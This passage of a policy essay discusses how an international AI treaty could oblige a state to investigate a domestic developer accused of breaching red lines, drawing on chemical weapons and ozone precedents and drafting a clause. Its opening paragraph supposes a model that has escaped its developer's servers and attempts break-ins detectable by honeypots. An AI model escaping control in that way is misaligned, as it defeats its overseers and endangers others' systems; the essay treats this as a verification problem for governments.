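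Brazil's complaint is about what a model can do, which electricity use does not show. If the model had escaped, Brazil might detect it with honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. A shared network of honeypots in many countries could show whether such attempts stopped after Japan shut the model down. But the network would detect nothing if the model had never left the developer's servers. In that case, the best outside warning would probably come from an employee, and other people would find it harder to check than an air measurement, which they can repeat.

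### What AI proposals would require

Researchers have proposed ways to create some of the missing evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and use. They include security features in AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies still need to be built or tested.

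These methods would require home and host states to do much more than answer letters. Iceland would have to make the data centre install the devices and let inspectors check them. Japan would have to protect employees who reported a breach to an international body, a protection California's whistleblower law does not provide. Because the methods are largely independent, a state that defeated one could still be caught by another.

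Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research, and track chips and how people use them. A home state would have to stop some of its own companies' work before anyone complained. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

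*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes inspecting governments instead of companies. A new international organisation would certify that a country's system for overseeing AI met agreed standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

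Certification would avoid some of Brazil's problems with proof. An auditor could read Japan's laws, count its inspectors and ask to see past cases without opening the developer's most secret files. But a good regulator can still miss a forbidden model, so Brazil would also need a way to make a specific accusation. Certifiers might also be reluctant to fail a country as important as the United States, because few governments could afford to ban imports that depended on American AI.

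### Four objections

Cost is a reasonable objection, but probably not a decisive one for the leading home states. China sent 320 people in seven two-week rounds to watch 16 plants, or about three people per plant at a time. Few companies build frontier models, so a rich government could afford permanent supervision on that scale. Finding people who understand the models would be harder, since developers want to hire them too. Smaller host states would probably need shared inspectors and financial help.

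Leaks are a more serious problem. The OPCW makes its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and it can keep sensitive documents locked up at the plant. But the convention exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff break confidentiality. A developer might reasonably find this unacceptable, because a thief could copy a model worth billions of dollars in one go. An AI treaty should keep the model's weights at the developer's site and let inspectors take away only test results. It could also set up a fund to compensate companies for leaks.

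Governments might also make accusations in bad faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this in its most intrusive inspections, which a state can demand at a specific site. Its Executive Council can stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote if it considers the request frivolous or abusive, and afterwards it can consider charging the requesting state for some of the cost. An AI treaty could do the same for full investigations. A simple request for an explanation would hardly need such safeguards, because it burdens the other state much less.

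The hardest objection to answer is that a state may protect its own company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats powerful states as the main threat, because they might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on evading verification. If the Japanese government had secretly ordered the forbidden model, Japan's own investigation would be worthless.

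A duty on the home state is therefore useful mainly against governments that are careless, poorly informed or reluctant. China seems to have had enough reason to act against small illegal factories, but a government might behave differently towards a company it considered vital to its economy or defence. For such cases, a treaty would need outside signals and inspectors who did not work for the home state.

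### The elements of a clause

Negotiators could combine the more useful parts of these models in a clause like this:

1. A party may ask another party to explain any matter that raises a doubt about a developer's compliance with a red line. If the request contains credible information that others can check, the other party must investigate.
2. The requested party must order the preservation of relevant records and model versions within 48 hours. It must reply within 10 days and report its findings within 60.
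3. Investigators independent of the developer must test the model version in question, examine the training and test records, and question the responsible staff.
4. The requested party must send its full report to the treaty's secretariat, which must keep it confidential and give the requesting party the findings and a description of anything withheld.
5. If the requested party refuses or misses a deadline without good reason, the secretariat may conduct the investigation itself. If that is also refused, the parties may suspend the refusing party's rights under the treaty, and a tribunal may take the refusal into account as evidence.

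The main choice in the first paragraph is how much evidence to require. A low standard suits accusers, who rarely have access to the company's files. Home states will want a higher one, such as reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, to protect companies from speculative demands for information. Under the draft, a doubt is enough to get an explanation, and checkable information is enough to start an investigation. This is much like the low threshold in the terrorism financing convention.

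A fixed deadline prevents a government from stalling, but home states could object that some tests take months and that a short deadline would produce a superficial report. The draft therefore sets separate deadlines for preserving evidence, replying and reporting. The secretariat could extend the 60 days if the investigators explained what they still had to do, but extending the 48 hours would defeat the purpose of that deadline.

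States will probably disagree most about the minimum inquiry. They could promise only to follow their ordinary procedures, as in the terrorism financing convention. This would respect differences between legal systems and be easier to accept, but a list of required steps would give Brazil something definite to check. Because the list might soon be out of date, the details belong in a technical annex that the parties can amend more easily than the treaty. China's report on CFC-11 shows why the list should cover methods as well as effort. Readers can learn little from the number of companies inspected unless they also know how officials chose the companies and what they tested.

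Sending the full report straight to Brazil would be faster and would let Brazil check the evidence itself, but Japan would worry about leaks to Brazilian companies. A secretariat is a safer recipient, but Brazil would have to trust its staff, and hackers would have a strong reason to attack an office that held secrets from several developers. The draft favours the secretariat because home states are unlikely to accept the direct route. The secretariat could reduce the risk from hackers by leaving the most sensitive files in Japan and sending people to read them there.

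A treaty could penalize refusal automatically or leave the penalty to a vote. If penalties were automatic, a powerful state could not use its allies to avoid them, but fewer states would join, and some innocent states would be penalized for protecting genuine secrets. With a vote, members could spare those innocent states, but they could also decide on political grounds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies mostly on political decisions for enforcement. Its members can restrict a state's rights and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Referral to the Security Council would put little pressure on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Trade restrictions on AI products and chips would hurt more, but would also hurt the countries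 that imposed them.

The draft makes the secretariat's right to investigate automatic but requires a vote to suspend rights. Japan could still refuse to let the secretariat's team in, and nobody could force it to open the developer's office. But by then it would have turned down a confidential channel it had agreed to in advance, so a tribunal would have a better reason to hold the refusal against it.
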